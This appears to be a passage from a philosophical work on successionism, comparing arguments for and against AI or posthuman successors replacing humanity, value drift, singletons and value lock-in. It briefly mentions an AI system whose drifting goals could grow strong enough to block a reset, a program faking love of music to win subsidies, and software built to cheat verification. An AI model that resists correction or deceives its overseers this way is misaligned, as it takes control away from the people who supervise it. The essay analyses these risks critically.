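Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for suitable successors to replace humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, traces the idea to Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. Moravec described himself in *Mind Children* as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

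*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most careful argument for replacement. It begins with the principle that we shouldn't make ourselves better off if this leaves future generations worse off by far more than we gain. The principle applies even though our choices affect who will be born. If people burn coal for another fifty years, the people of 2200 will be worse off than the inhabitants of a cleaner world would have been. But most of them would never have existed in the cleaner world, and most may still be glad to be alive. If burning the coal is still wrong, the reason can't be that it makes particular people worse off than they would have been.

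Shiller thinks the same kind of reason must favour raising future well-being when this costs us comparatively little. When a choice decides which people will exist, no particular person gains or loses from it, so there is hardly any difference between harming future generations and failing to benefit them. The rest of the argument is short:

1. People will be able to make artificial beings with every trait that matters morally, including consciousness.
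2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. The land, energy and effort that support humans could support these beings in much better lives.
4. So once such beings are possible, the "good and decent thing" is to let them replace us.

He attaches strict conditions. Nobody should force the change on living people, nobody should have to commit suicide, and anyone who wants natural children may have them. Humanity would dwindle instead. If every couple had one child, a population of eight billion would fall below one person after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. The last humans need not be lonely, because their artificial descendants would keep them company.

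One objection is that human imperfection gives life depth, because an achievement means little if nobody could have failed at it. Shiller answers that designers could make artificial beings imperfect too. This is a good answer, but it makes the second premise more demanding, since the designers would have to choose the right imperfections. Developers can't yet choose an AI system's values nearly that precisely.

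The third premise raises a bigger problem. If successors could live on other planets or around other stars, they wouldn't need Earth. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans would keep 0.01 per cent of all resources. Taking that as well would end humanity and raise the successors' share by about a hundredth of one per cent. Shiller's own principle requires a large benefit for a small sacrifice, and this would be the reverse. His argument is stronger if successors can't leave Earth, because humans would then use a large part of the available resources.

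Other successionists care less about well-being. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: no single authority governs humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. Even if he is right that succession will happen, that wouldn't make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good.

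Daniel Faggella, who runs a podcast about what should come after humanity, looks for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of that podcast, Hanson requires a successor to be adaptive, which fits his worry about cultural drift. The condition makes sense, because a wonderful successor that died out within a century would do little to make up for the loss of humanity. But it can't be the only condition, because Carlsmith's locusts, which burn galaxies to spread faster, would easily meet it.

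Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, goes further and argues that our extinction, once we had built intelligent machines, would be the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth. Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026) gives the idea a religious tone, presenting humans as existing to bring about what comes next. It opens with an August 2014 post in which Elon Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for machines. In October 2026, he presented the outcome he had feared as a possible success. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still warns about the risks of AI. His 2026 remark is weak evidence that he wants humans gone, because he didn't say whether they would still be around.

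### Successors who used to be human

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, can agree that posthuman lives would be better and still dislike Shiller's plan, because they want humans to have those lives. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander "the greater part of our potential". If Ana's sister could become posthuman herself, it would be a waste to let her die so that a better machine could use her share of the electricity.

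Becoming posthuman has two advantages over being replaced by separate machines. People choose the change for themselves, and they keep their memories, friendships and at least some of their values. Both advantages shrink if a person can't survive so much change, or if competition leaves people no real alternative.

Peter Thiel, the technology investor, seems to hold a version of this view. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces a June 2025 exchange in which the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that he would prefer the human race to endure. After hesitating so long that Douthat remarked on it, Thiel said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather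 keep his own body than have a computer program simulate him. His hesitation is what one would expect from a man who wants humans to survive as something very different, though it sounds alarming out of context.

Bostrom could accept either route because he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. A painful toothache is equally bad in both, so preferring neurons looks arbitrary. But the mind does have to be conscious. Torres imagines a world exactly like ours except that the people who play music, write poems and sit in bars feel nothing. Many people who would welcome successors would call that world worthless. Replacing humans with such beings would be no better than humans dying out and leaving nobody.

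Torres describes both successionists and transhumanists as "pro-extinctionist", and sees their quarrel as being about which kind of extinction is best. Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace humans from those who say the two could coexist, but argues that coexistence is implausible because ordinary humans would have no useful role in a posthuman world and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

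Torres's paper on superintelligence defines pro-extinctionism as the view that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. The label fits Shiller, but it is harder to apply to people who would be content with either outcome. Bostrom's indifference to what minds are made of doesn't imply that being extinct would be better. The argument against coexistence is also a prediction about what posthumans would do, and someone can favour creating posthumans while hoping the prediction is false. Similarly, people can favour cars without favouring road deaths, but they should explain how to prevent those deaths, and Torres is right to ask transhumanists for something similar.

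### The case for humans in particular

Three philosophers have tried to explain why preferring humans might not be mere bias, even if successors would be happier, cleverer and kinder.

Nicholas Agar defends species-relativism about valuable experiences. In a passage Rueda quotes, he says that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. For example, a father may treasure the afternoon he taught his daughter to swim. A posthuman who could instantly install the skill in a child would never have such an afternoon, and might not see what was missing. Neither would be mistaken, so humans could have good reason to avoid a posthuman future even if the posthumans had no reason to regret it.

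The weakness of this view is that it ties values to species. Two members of the same species, such as a monk and a gambler, may share hardly any values, while an upload would at first share nearly all the values of its original. Agar's argument seems to depend on how minds work and what they care about, so it gives people a reason to want successors with similar minds, but not much reason to insist on human DNA.

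Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans more directly in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He rejected the comparison that critics draw between such loyalty and racism. Racists, he argued, seldom give skin colour as their whole reason for turning someone away and usually invent a claim about the person's character or abilities, whereas people accept "she's a human being" as a sufficient reason for pulling a stranger from a river. Williams also denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant, and thought that people could look after one another without believing in their own cosmic importance.

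Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left for humans would be "Which side are you on?", and that a human who checked the aliens' reasoning, found nothing wrong with it and agreed to help them would have misunderstood the situation.

In a reply that borrowed Williams's title, Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours enhancement, wrote that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Williams's example is most persuasive when the aliens arrive to get rid of us, since few people think we must cooperate with that. It helps less with successors whom humans have made, raised or become. A mother whose son has uploaded his mind may not know which side she is on, or may deny that there are sides. Loyalty to humans could justify keeping a home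 for them, but hardly mistreating billions of successors for a trivial human benefit.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, nobody dies early but everyone becomes infertile. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see no point in starting work on a cure that would take fifty years. People who don't believe in a personal afterlife seem to rely on a collective one, in which other people live on after them.

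Scheffler later added that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Torres quotes him as saying that part of what shocks us about extinction is the thought of "no more beautiful singing or graceful dancing or intimate friendship".

The philosopher John Danaher draws the opposite conclusion from the first of these arguments. If our lives draw meaning from the human-like lives that will follow them, artificial offspring could provide those lives, perhaps better than biological children would. Scheffler's asteroid scenario is a case of final extinction, in which nobody is left, so it doesn't show that people would despair if they had successors.

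How well Danaher's suggestion works depends on the project. A mathematician could be glad that successors would read her proofs. The cancer researcher would gain nothing from successors who never got cancer. A woman who records the folk songs of her valley would want somebody to sing them, and might not be satisfied with a machine that stored them perfectly but never felt like singing. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to care what successors care about, but only sometimes a reason to care whether they are human.

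### Whether humans could have a duty to die out

Savulescu proposes that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the child likely to have the best life. Rueda considers extending this principle to humanity as a whole, so that humanity should direct enhancement towards creating posthumans if they would have the best lives. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity.

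Complete impartiality about who enjoys well-being implies that humans should die out if resources can't support both them and posthumans, and the posthumans would have more well-being in total. For example, six billion posthumans, each with twice the well-being of a human, would have more than ten billion humans. On this view, dying out would be part of humanity's duty rather than an act of exceptional generosity.

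Rueda then gives three objections, and thinks they defeat the principle:

- **Replacement.** Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live together for a long time, perhaps with new hierarchies or violence. A defender could reply that a mixed world might still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle aims at complete replacement, so a mixed world would not satisfy it.
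- **Justice between generations.** Humans would pay for the programme, and laboratory animals would suffer for it, while posthumans received most of the benefit. A defender could say that posthuman bliss might be great enough to justify this, and that humans would enjoy some of the enhancements along the way. But an asteroid or a nuclear war might end the programme halfway, after people had paid the costs.
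- **Alignment.** Posthumans might not value what we planned for them. Bostrom defends posthuman capacities by appealing to things people already value, such as health and intelligence. But he also says that we can no more imagine posthuman lives than a chimpanzee can imagine ours, which makes it difficult to know what posthumans would want.

The first two objections concern the transition to a posthuman world. They would lose much of their force if the transition were slow, cheap and voluntary, and they don't show that the resulting world would be worse than ours. The third objection concerns that world itself, because it casts doubt on the claim that posthuman lives would be better in any sense we could recognise.

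Rueda also mentions what may be the most damaging problem, which is that posthumans might become dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in favour of something better still. If every generation had to make way for a superior one on principle, those who existed would keep being sacrificed to those who didn't yet, and no generation would be allowed to stay and enjoy its well-being.

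### What living people have not agreed to

A world of successors could be better than ours, and bringing it about could still seriously wrong the people who were here first. Similarly, if a developer demolishes a family's house while they are on holiday and builds a better one for somebody else, the developer has wronged the family, even if the street looks nicer and the new residents are happier than the family ever was.

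This wrong is central to some moral theories, such as contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In an earlier paper that Torres quotes, Finneron-Burns concludes that a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". On this view, the slow, voluntary ending in Shiller's proposal could be permissible, but replacement that harmed people against their will would not be, however happy the successors were.

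In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) raises this objection to views she encountered after moving to San Francisco. She reports hearing people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She thinks this is a minority view, and she is more troubled by a common and supposedly optimistic plan called handover, in which humans survive in comfort while a benevolent AI decides the direction of civilization. An employee of a large AI company told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. She asks what part the consent of most of humanity plays in this plan.

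Her evidence is a few weeks of conversation in one city, so it can't show much about how common such opinions are. The question about consent doesn't depend on how many people hold these opinions. It also applies to handover, which would take away power that people never agreed to give up.

Real consent to complete replacement would be almost impossible to obtain. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist. If one person in every 100,000 wanted humanity to continue and had children who felt the same, there would be 80,000 such people today, twice the highest estimate. Selection would favour them because everyone else would leave fewer descendants. A voluntary plan would therefore probably leave a small human population, and replacing everyone would eventually require putting pressure on the people who refused.

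Future people further complicate the question of consent. Ana's sister can decide whether to have children, but children who never exist can't object, and children born into the last small community never agreed to be among the last. If they were lonely, their grandparents' consent would not answer their complaint.

### Where the positions really part

To make the disagreements easier to see, the table starts from an ending with as little wrong with it as possible and changes one feature at a time. In the starting case, the last biological human has died of old age, everyone before her chose freely, and the successors are conscious, happy and fond of most of what humans were fond of. The successionist in the table cares about well-being, as Shiller does, and the conservative values humanity in particular.

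| Ending | Successionist | Equivalence theorist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Good | Not bad | A real loss |
| The successors feel nothing | A disaster | Not bad | A greater loss |
| The successors are happy but care about nothing humans cared about | Good | Not bad | A greater loss |
| The successors took over by killing everyone | Wrong, though the result may be good | Terrible | Terrible |

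For successionists, who favour replacement, the most important question is whether the successors would be conscious. Future discoveries could also help most with this question, because whether a machine feels anything is presumably a matter of fact, even if nobody yet knows how to find out. Successionists need to be very confident that the successors would be conscious before the last humans die out, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

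The equivalence view has the odd implication that a universe of machines without consciousness is no worse than one full of joy, provided nobody suffered in the transition. Torres softens this by admitting some sympathy with further-loss views. People who share the equivalence theorist's concern for actual victims may still want someone conscious to exist afterwards.

People who agree about consciousness still disagree about how much continuity of values matters. Finneron-Burns describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which humans go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch and doesn't know that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. If so, successors who preserved our culture and history might carry on more of humanity than humans who had forgotten both. Hanson would accept much stranger successors, as long as they lasted.

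No discovery about successors could settle the question of partiality. A conservative could know that successors would be conscious, happy and good, and still mourn humanity. A father who saves his daughter from a fire before two strangers isn't mistaken about how much the strangers matter, but most people would think less of him if he let a whole town burn to spare her a scratch. Loyalty to humanity presumably has a limit too, but Williams didn't say where it lies, and successionists haven't shown that such loyalty should carry no weight.

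## Whether drift and displacement can be prevented

People who would consider the loss of humanity a harm, or who just want to keep their own homes and characters, have several possible remedies. One careful upload could carry out the least ambitious alone, while the most ambitious would need the whole world to cooperate or obey.

| Remedy | Persons now alive | Human population | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
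| Exact copying | Helps only people who can survive uploading | No protection | Safe until the copies learn or edit themselves |
| Safety pacts | Keep people close to their earlier selves | No protection | Safe only among those who make pacts |
| Taxes and subsidies | Protect livelihoods | Safe if the law favours biological humans | Safe while the law lasts |
| Worldwide control of competition | Safe if the rules protect them | Safe if the rules protect it | Safe if the founders wrote them into the rules |

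### Copying without errors

An error-correcting code adds extra information to a file so that a computer can find and repair damage. The simplest kind stores every bit several times and uses the majority value. Suppose an upload takes up 2 million gigabytes and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. A single copy would contain about 16 billion wrong bits. If the computer stored every bit five times, the chance of even one wrong bit in the whole upload would be about one in seven.

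Bostrom adds that technicians could check each copy against its original several times before running it. Biological reproduction could also become more exact. Doctors could scan embryos for unwanted mutations, and cloning would avoid the reshuffling of genes that makes children differ from their parents.

But even a perfect copy of Ana, the uploaded lawyer, will change as she learns, gains experience and meets persuasive people. If she combines her mental modules with other people's, or installs a new ability, the mixture may behave in ways that nobody predicted from the parts. Bostrom thinks that preventing all such change might require what he calls a "fossilized world", a society that banned personal experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of social life.

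Even exact copying would not be enough, because selection can work on differences that already exist. In the earlier example, a hundred uploads willing to work for very low wages took over a population of ten thousand, although every copy was exact. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread. For exact copying to protect everyone else's values, these people would have to disappear first, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He would still use prevention where it would take few resources and the harm is clear, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

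### Pacts that undo a change

Before she first edits herself, Ana could make what Bostrom calls a safety pact. She would give people she trusts the power to undo her edits if they believed she had become someone she would not have approved of beforehand. She could also appoint a copy of herself as overseer and give it, for example, a month to cancel each edit. If the edited Ana finished more contracts but no longer cared about her daughter, the copy could restore the earlier version.

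This should work well against sudden mistakes, but slow change is harder to handle. If Ana makes a new overseer each year from her latest self, each one may approve another small reduction in her love, and little of it may be left after fifty years. If she keeps the original overseer for ever, that copy may cancel changes that were moral learning. An overseer may also drift if she lives through the same fifty years, and if she spends them in storage, she will understand little of the world she wakes up in.

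The overseer also needs the power to enforce her decision on someone who may by then be faster, cleverer and opposed to it. The pact doesn't bind people who haven't made it, and lenders might prefer to finance uploads who have no pact and can adapt to any job. Ana's family could then keep its character while its share of the population shrank.

AI developers could use a similar safeguard. Assadi suggests that if an AI system's goals drift, developers may be able to reset it to an earlier state. But someone would have to notice the drift before the system became powerful enough to prevent the reset.

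### Taxing some kinds of mind and subsidising others

If nobody can stop ruthless competitors from appearing, a government could try to make ruthlessness less advantageous. Bostrom describes this as changing the fitness function, meaning the relation between an agent's traits and how well it spreads. He denies that this would mean protecting the weak, because laws and customs already help to determine who counts as strong. For example, how well a debt collector does depends on whether the country enforces debts.

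His main example is the uploads who hire outside modules to do their thinking until nobody may be conscious. A ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive, since he assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and to subsidise conscious, eudaemonic minds. Suppose an outsourcer clears $3,000 a year after paying for hardware, while an upload who does her own thinking clears only $1,500. With equal numbers of each, a tax of $750 on every outsourcer could pay for a subsidy of $750 to every upload who thinks for herself. Both would then clear $2,250, and neither could multiply faster. People would still outsource work where it saved them more than the tax.

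The government would not have to favour eudaemonic minds in every trade. Bostrom accepts that other agents could be harmless or very useful, as many other species are to humans. He wants to restrain agents that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic minds to live.

A tax office would need a way to tell which minds deserved the subsidy. An efficient program that felt nothing might learn to say that it loved music, and a test based on behaviour would subsidise the most convincing imitations. Officials could inspect the program directly, but they would first need to know which observable features indicate consciousness. The scheme would also not help biological humans as such unless legislators explicitly included them.

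Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might fail here, even though people who value joy can spend their own money on it, as the widow does on her oak. Without such a failure, the state might not need to do any of this, just as governments don't usually tax investment to make sure that people go on holiday.

Property is never perfectly safe. Powerful rivals might take it by force or through biased laws, and much of the universe belongs to nobody yet, so the most efficient agents could claim it first. *How to Make the Future Better* raises this problem within the solar system, where the unclaimed energy could be a billion times what Earth receives from the sun. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could take that energy and become permanently richer than its rivals without fighting anyone.

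Another reason is that eudaemonic agents may not stay eudaemonic. If 1 per cent of each generation lost interest in everything except growth and none regained it, about 37 per cent of the original group's descendants would still be eudaemonic after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500. To keep that share stable, as many agents would have to change back as were lost.

Finally, people may want a joyful future to exist and still not pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to preserve eudaemonic life if all the others did too. Together they would raise $100 million, but each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference. So everyone might spend the money on something else, and the future they all wanted would not come about.

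A compulsory tax handles this last problem well, because nobody can leave the payment to others. It handles drift less well, since voters' values may change until they see no reason to subsidise music or friendship. Ana's copies could also vote the tax away if the country had not limited their votes.

### Why one country might not be enough

The tax would make a country less productive, and its rivals might not impose it. Suppose Ana's country taxes outsourcing and its economy doubles every five weeks, while a neighbour with an equally large economy has no such tax and doubles every four weeks. After a year the neighbour's economy is about six times as large. Ana's country may then have to repeal the tax or accept a steadily shrinking share of the world economy. Bostrom argues that selection among minds within a country would give way to selection among countries, with the same result.

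He concludes that only a single worldwide power, or singleton, could control evolution for long. With no outside competitors, it could put joy ahead of output without falling behind. It would also have to prevent rivals from emerging within it, perhaps by taxing different kinds of mind differently and banning the creation of the most dangerous ones.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, an extremely powerful and benevolent machine, a stable alliance of leading states, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton therefore need not be a dictatorship or even a government. It could interfere very little with daily life and allow experiments, because it could step in later if one went badly wrong.

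War might also lead to a kind of singleton, in the form of the winning alliance. Bostrom doubts that a general struggle over resources would divide neatly between eudaemonic agents and everyone else. Alliances would probably be mixed, and mind scans might let members prove that they could never change sides. A eudaemonic agent, such as a poet, who joined the winning alliance early could then be permanently safe. Bostrom thinks it would be better to create a singleton without the fighting.

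Settlers at distant stars would be hard to police. Bostrom proposes giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to all descendants, with checks that become stricter as technology improves. The checks would have to keep improving, because a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of defection in each generation would make a breakaway more than 99 per cent likely within 5,000 generations. If the chance halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below one in 500 for ever, but that standard would be hard to meet for a civilization spread over many stars.

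### How likely competition is to decide the future

Assadi thinks there are ways to control competition without a singleton. Any one of three conditions might prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, which almost nobody would have chosen.

A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful in the long run. It might form if national elites gradually gave up power, or if one country outgrew all the others. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of the world's output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar proportional increase could give one of today's largest economies nearly all of it. But no state has ever ruled the world, and even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

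Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. States could similarly enforce a treaty by placing large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke it, or by jointly building robots to enforce it. But jointly built robots may not be trustworthy. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

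The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let communities ignore rivals that outgrew them. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will move groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

Assadi's formula for a lower bound, which gave 22 per cent in the earlier example, is:

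P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If each of the three probabilities is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the bound falls to 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent with equal probabilities, someone would have to give each condition nearly an 80 per cent chance of being met if the earlier ones had failed.

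The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. Someone who thinks it only 80 per cent likely in that case would lower the bound to 10 per cent. Assadi also says to lower the bound to account for the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AI takes over, before competition can produce that future. A 20 per cent chance of such a disaster would reduce the bound from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

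The conditions are also probably not independent, because distrust that prevented a world government could easily prevent treaties too. Someone who thinks strong coordination has an even chance in general should therefore probably give it a lower chance in a world where no government has formed.

The bound applies to whether people choose their future, not to how good that future is. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says he expects the inhabitants of almost any future to think it a reasonable way for things to be. Their approval would not show that anyone had chosen it beforehand. People also can't properly choose a future they can't foresee, and nobody now knows what today's decisions will mean in a million years.

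### Whether values and competition will come apart

The argument so far depends on competition continuing to change what agents want. That might stop if agents learned to build successors that shared their goals exactly. The music lover who put off building her concert hall could then be sure that her descendants would still want to build it. Competition would still select strategies, machines and weapons, but the mixture of values in the world would stay much as it was when agents gained this ability.

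Assadi gives two reasons to think AI systems could prevent value drift. Human values change partly because people die and their heirs disagree with them, but an AI system need not age. It could also store a detailed record of its goals with almost no loss, whereas people today rely on books, which always leave something out.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Robin Hanson replies that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet what they want often changes greatly. Individual people change their values within one lifetime, and old software tends to stop working well even when its files are undamaged. These comparisons show that long life isn't sufficient, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that exact checking could keep values stable,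 because no city has ever been able to compare its present values with a perfect copy of its founders.

A deeper difficulty is that checking takes time and resources, and some agents will care less about it than others. Suppose a careful lineage of AI systems tests every new design until it is sure that the successor shares its goals. It grows by 20 per cent each generation. A careless lineage skips the tests and grows by 25 per cent, but in each generation 5 per cent of the part that still holds the founders' values loses them. After fifty generations, the careful lineage is about 9,100 times its original size and its values are intact. The careless lineage is about 70,000 times its original size, but the part that still holds its founders' values is only about 5,400 times the original size.

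The careful founders did better by their own goals than the careless founders did by theirs. But if the two lineages started out equal, the careless one now controls almost nine-tenths of everything, and most of what it controls serves values that neither set of founders held. Agents who wanted powerful descendants, whatever those descendants valued, would have no reason to regret this. If testing took no resources, both lineages could grow at 25 per cent, and the careful one would not fall behind.

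How far successors' values can stay independent of competition therefore depends largely on the resources needed to preserve those values. Preserving them should take few resources in exact copies and many in new kinds of mind, because nobody has yet seen how new kinds behave in unfamiliar conditions. States that policed their citizens' beliefs most strictly have not generally become the most powerful, which suggests that keeping values uniform has taken substantial resources so far, though censors and secret police are crude tools compared with direct inspection of a program.

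Preserving values faithfully might carry little competitive disadvantage once there were no better designs left to discover. By then, however, competition might already have determined which values survived. Assadi makes a similar point about any late attempt to take control of the future, since the people making the choice would be products of the earlier competition.

### How values could become permanent

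A change that made values permanent could come long before technological progress ends. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The feature may still change after that time. For example, if a ruler's decision made it nearly certain that humans would eventually lose the vote, that outcome would be locked in while they were still voting.

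No ruler's plans have survived for long, because rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, new inventions upset their plans or foreigners invaded. Advanced technology could remove all four causes, so it may be possible to prevent drift and displacement even though history seems to suggest otherwise. Forethought compares the past to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles in a slot.

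For example, a dominant power could try to make a constitution permanent by training an AI system to understand it and want to enforce it. The power would give that system control of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obeyed the system's rulings. It would keep copies of the system in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever the working systems had learned enough that they might have changed, the power would start up the original version to check them. Forethought likens this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the American constitution means.

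The original version might misunderstand new situations as badly as Ana's stored overseer would. And if its developers got its goals slightly wrong, the copies and checks would preserve the mistake.

A ruler might not need to plan from the start to rule forever. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty. Ten such periods would last more than 10,000 years. If each extension after the first decade had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all nine would succeed is about 63 per cent. The critical moment could therefore come while the government's power still looked temporary.

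Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will have effects of this kind. It estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or loss of power to AI. This is a rough judgement, but it gives today's choices much more lasting influence than the common view that their effects will eventually fade.

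### What permanent control could cost

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could reduce some risks while increasing the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that such a tyranny could be unusually stable. Its leaders would see no freer country whose success might make them doubt their own system. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody. They could even make stagnation their policy, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes might threaten the regime.

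Technology could remove the usual sources of resistance to dictatorship. Forethought imagines Joseph Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. A later dictator might design citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and so need fewer police. If asked whether they were free, those citizens might all enthusiastically say yes.

Even well-meaning founders could do lasting harm by making their values permanent. If the governments of 1700 had been able to do this, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and Forethought asks whether the same is true of morality. Parents who could design their children's moral views would probably choose views close to their own, and that source of progress would disappear.

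In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the Forethought essay, MacAskill (2025) says that committing now to one vision of an ideal world would be a great mistake, because people know too little about what is possible and have probably not finished learning what is good. He would first aim for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards nearly the best outcome, whatever that turned out to be. Such a society would probably face very little risk of catastrophe, contain many moral outlooks, keep many futures open and make major decisions after careful thought.

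The series also recommends explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a treaty might ban claims to other star systems for fifty years, then expire unless the parties renewed it. This would give people time to think without binding their descendants forever. But anyone who benefited from the treaty could use those fifty years to secure a hundred-year extension, so an expiry date would help only if no party had become strong enough to ignore it.

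The control needed to stop locust-like agents frightens Joe Carlsmith, but he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it. Assadi is more hesitant about acting on such conclusions. He suggests that multilateral agreements may be more promising than a world government, and notes that if competition drives history, deliberate efforts to stop it may achieve little.

### The case for leaving descendants free

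Hanson thinks that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, proposed preserving a variety of values, with international rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market. It accepted that people might have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to enforce such rules could also impose its own values on everyone. Competition may eventually make values more alike too, but he guesses that central regulation would do this much faster.

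He suspects that many people want regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He makes an exception for MacAskill, who is less sure that today's popular values are right. He also doubts that one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world and take it over. He expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

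That last prospect is little comfort to someone living under a tyranny that has already lasted more than a century. There is also some tension between Hanson's two main objections. If values drift even in minds that never die, a world government would have trouble keeping its own values, which would make it a less permanent danger but also poor at protecting anyone else's. If it could keep them, it might preserve eudaemonic life forever or preserve a terrible mistake, because bad founders could use a reliable method of lock-in as well as good ones.

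Leaving descendants free to want anything carries a different risk, because they might come to want the land on which the last humans live. Even Hanson's descendants, whom he would leave free to become very strange, would need some protection from each other to stay free. A world order could restrict only what agents do, such as by forbidding them to kill or rob anyone, without trying to settle what they should want. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be this minimal.

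Such rules would protect individuals and the human population better than they would protect human values. The widow's grandson could still lose interest in the oak and cut it down to build a terrace, but the rules would prevent any successor from taking the garden from him.
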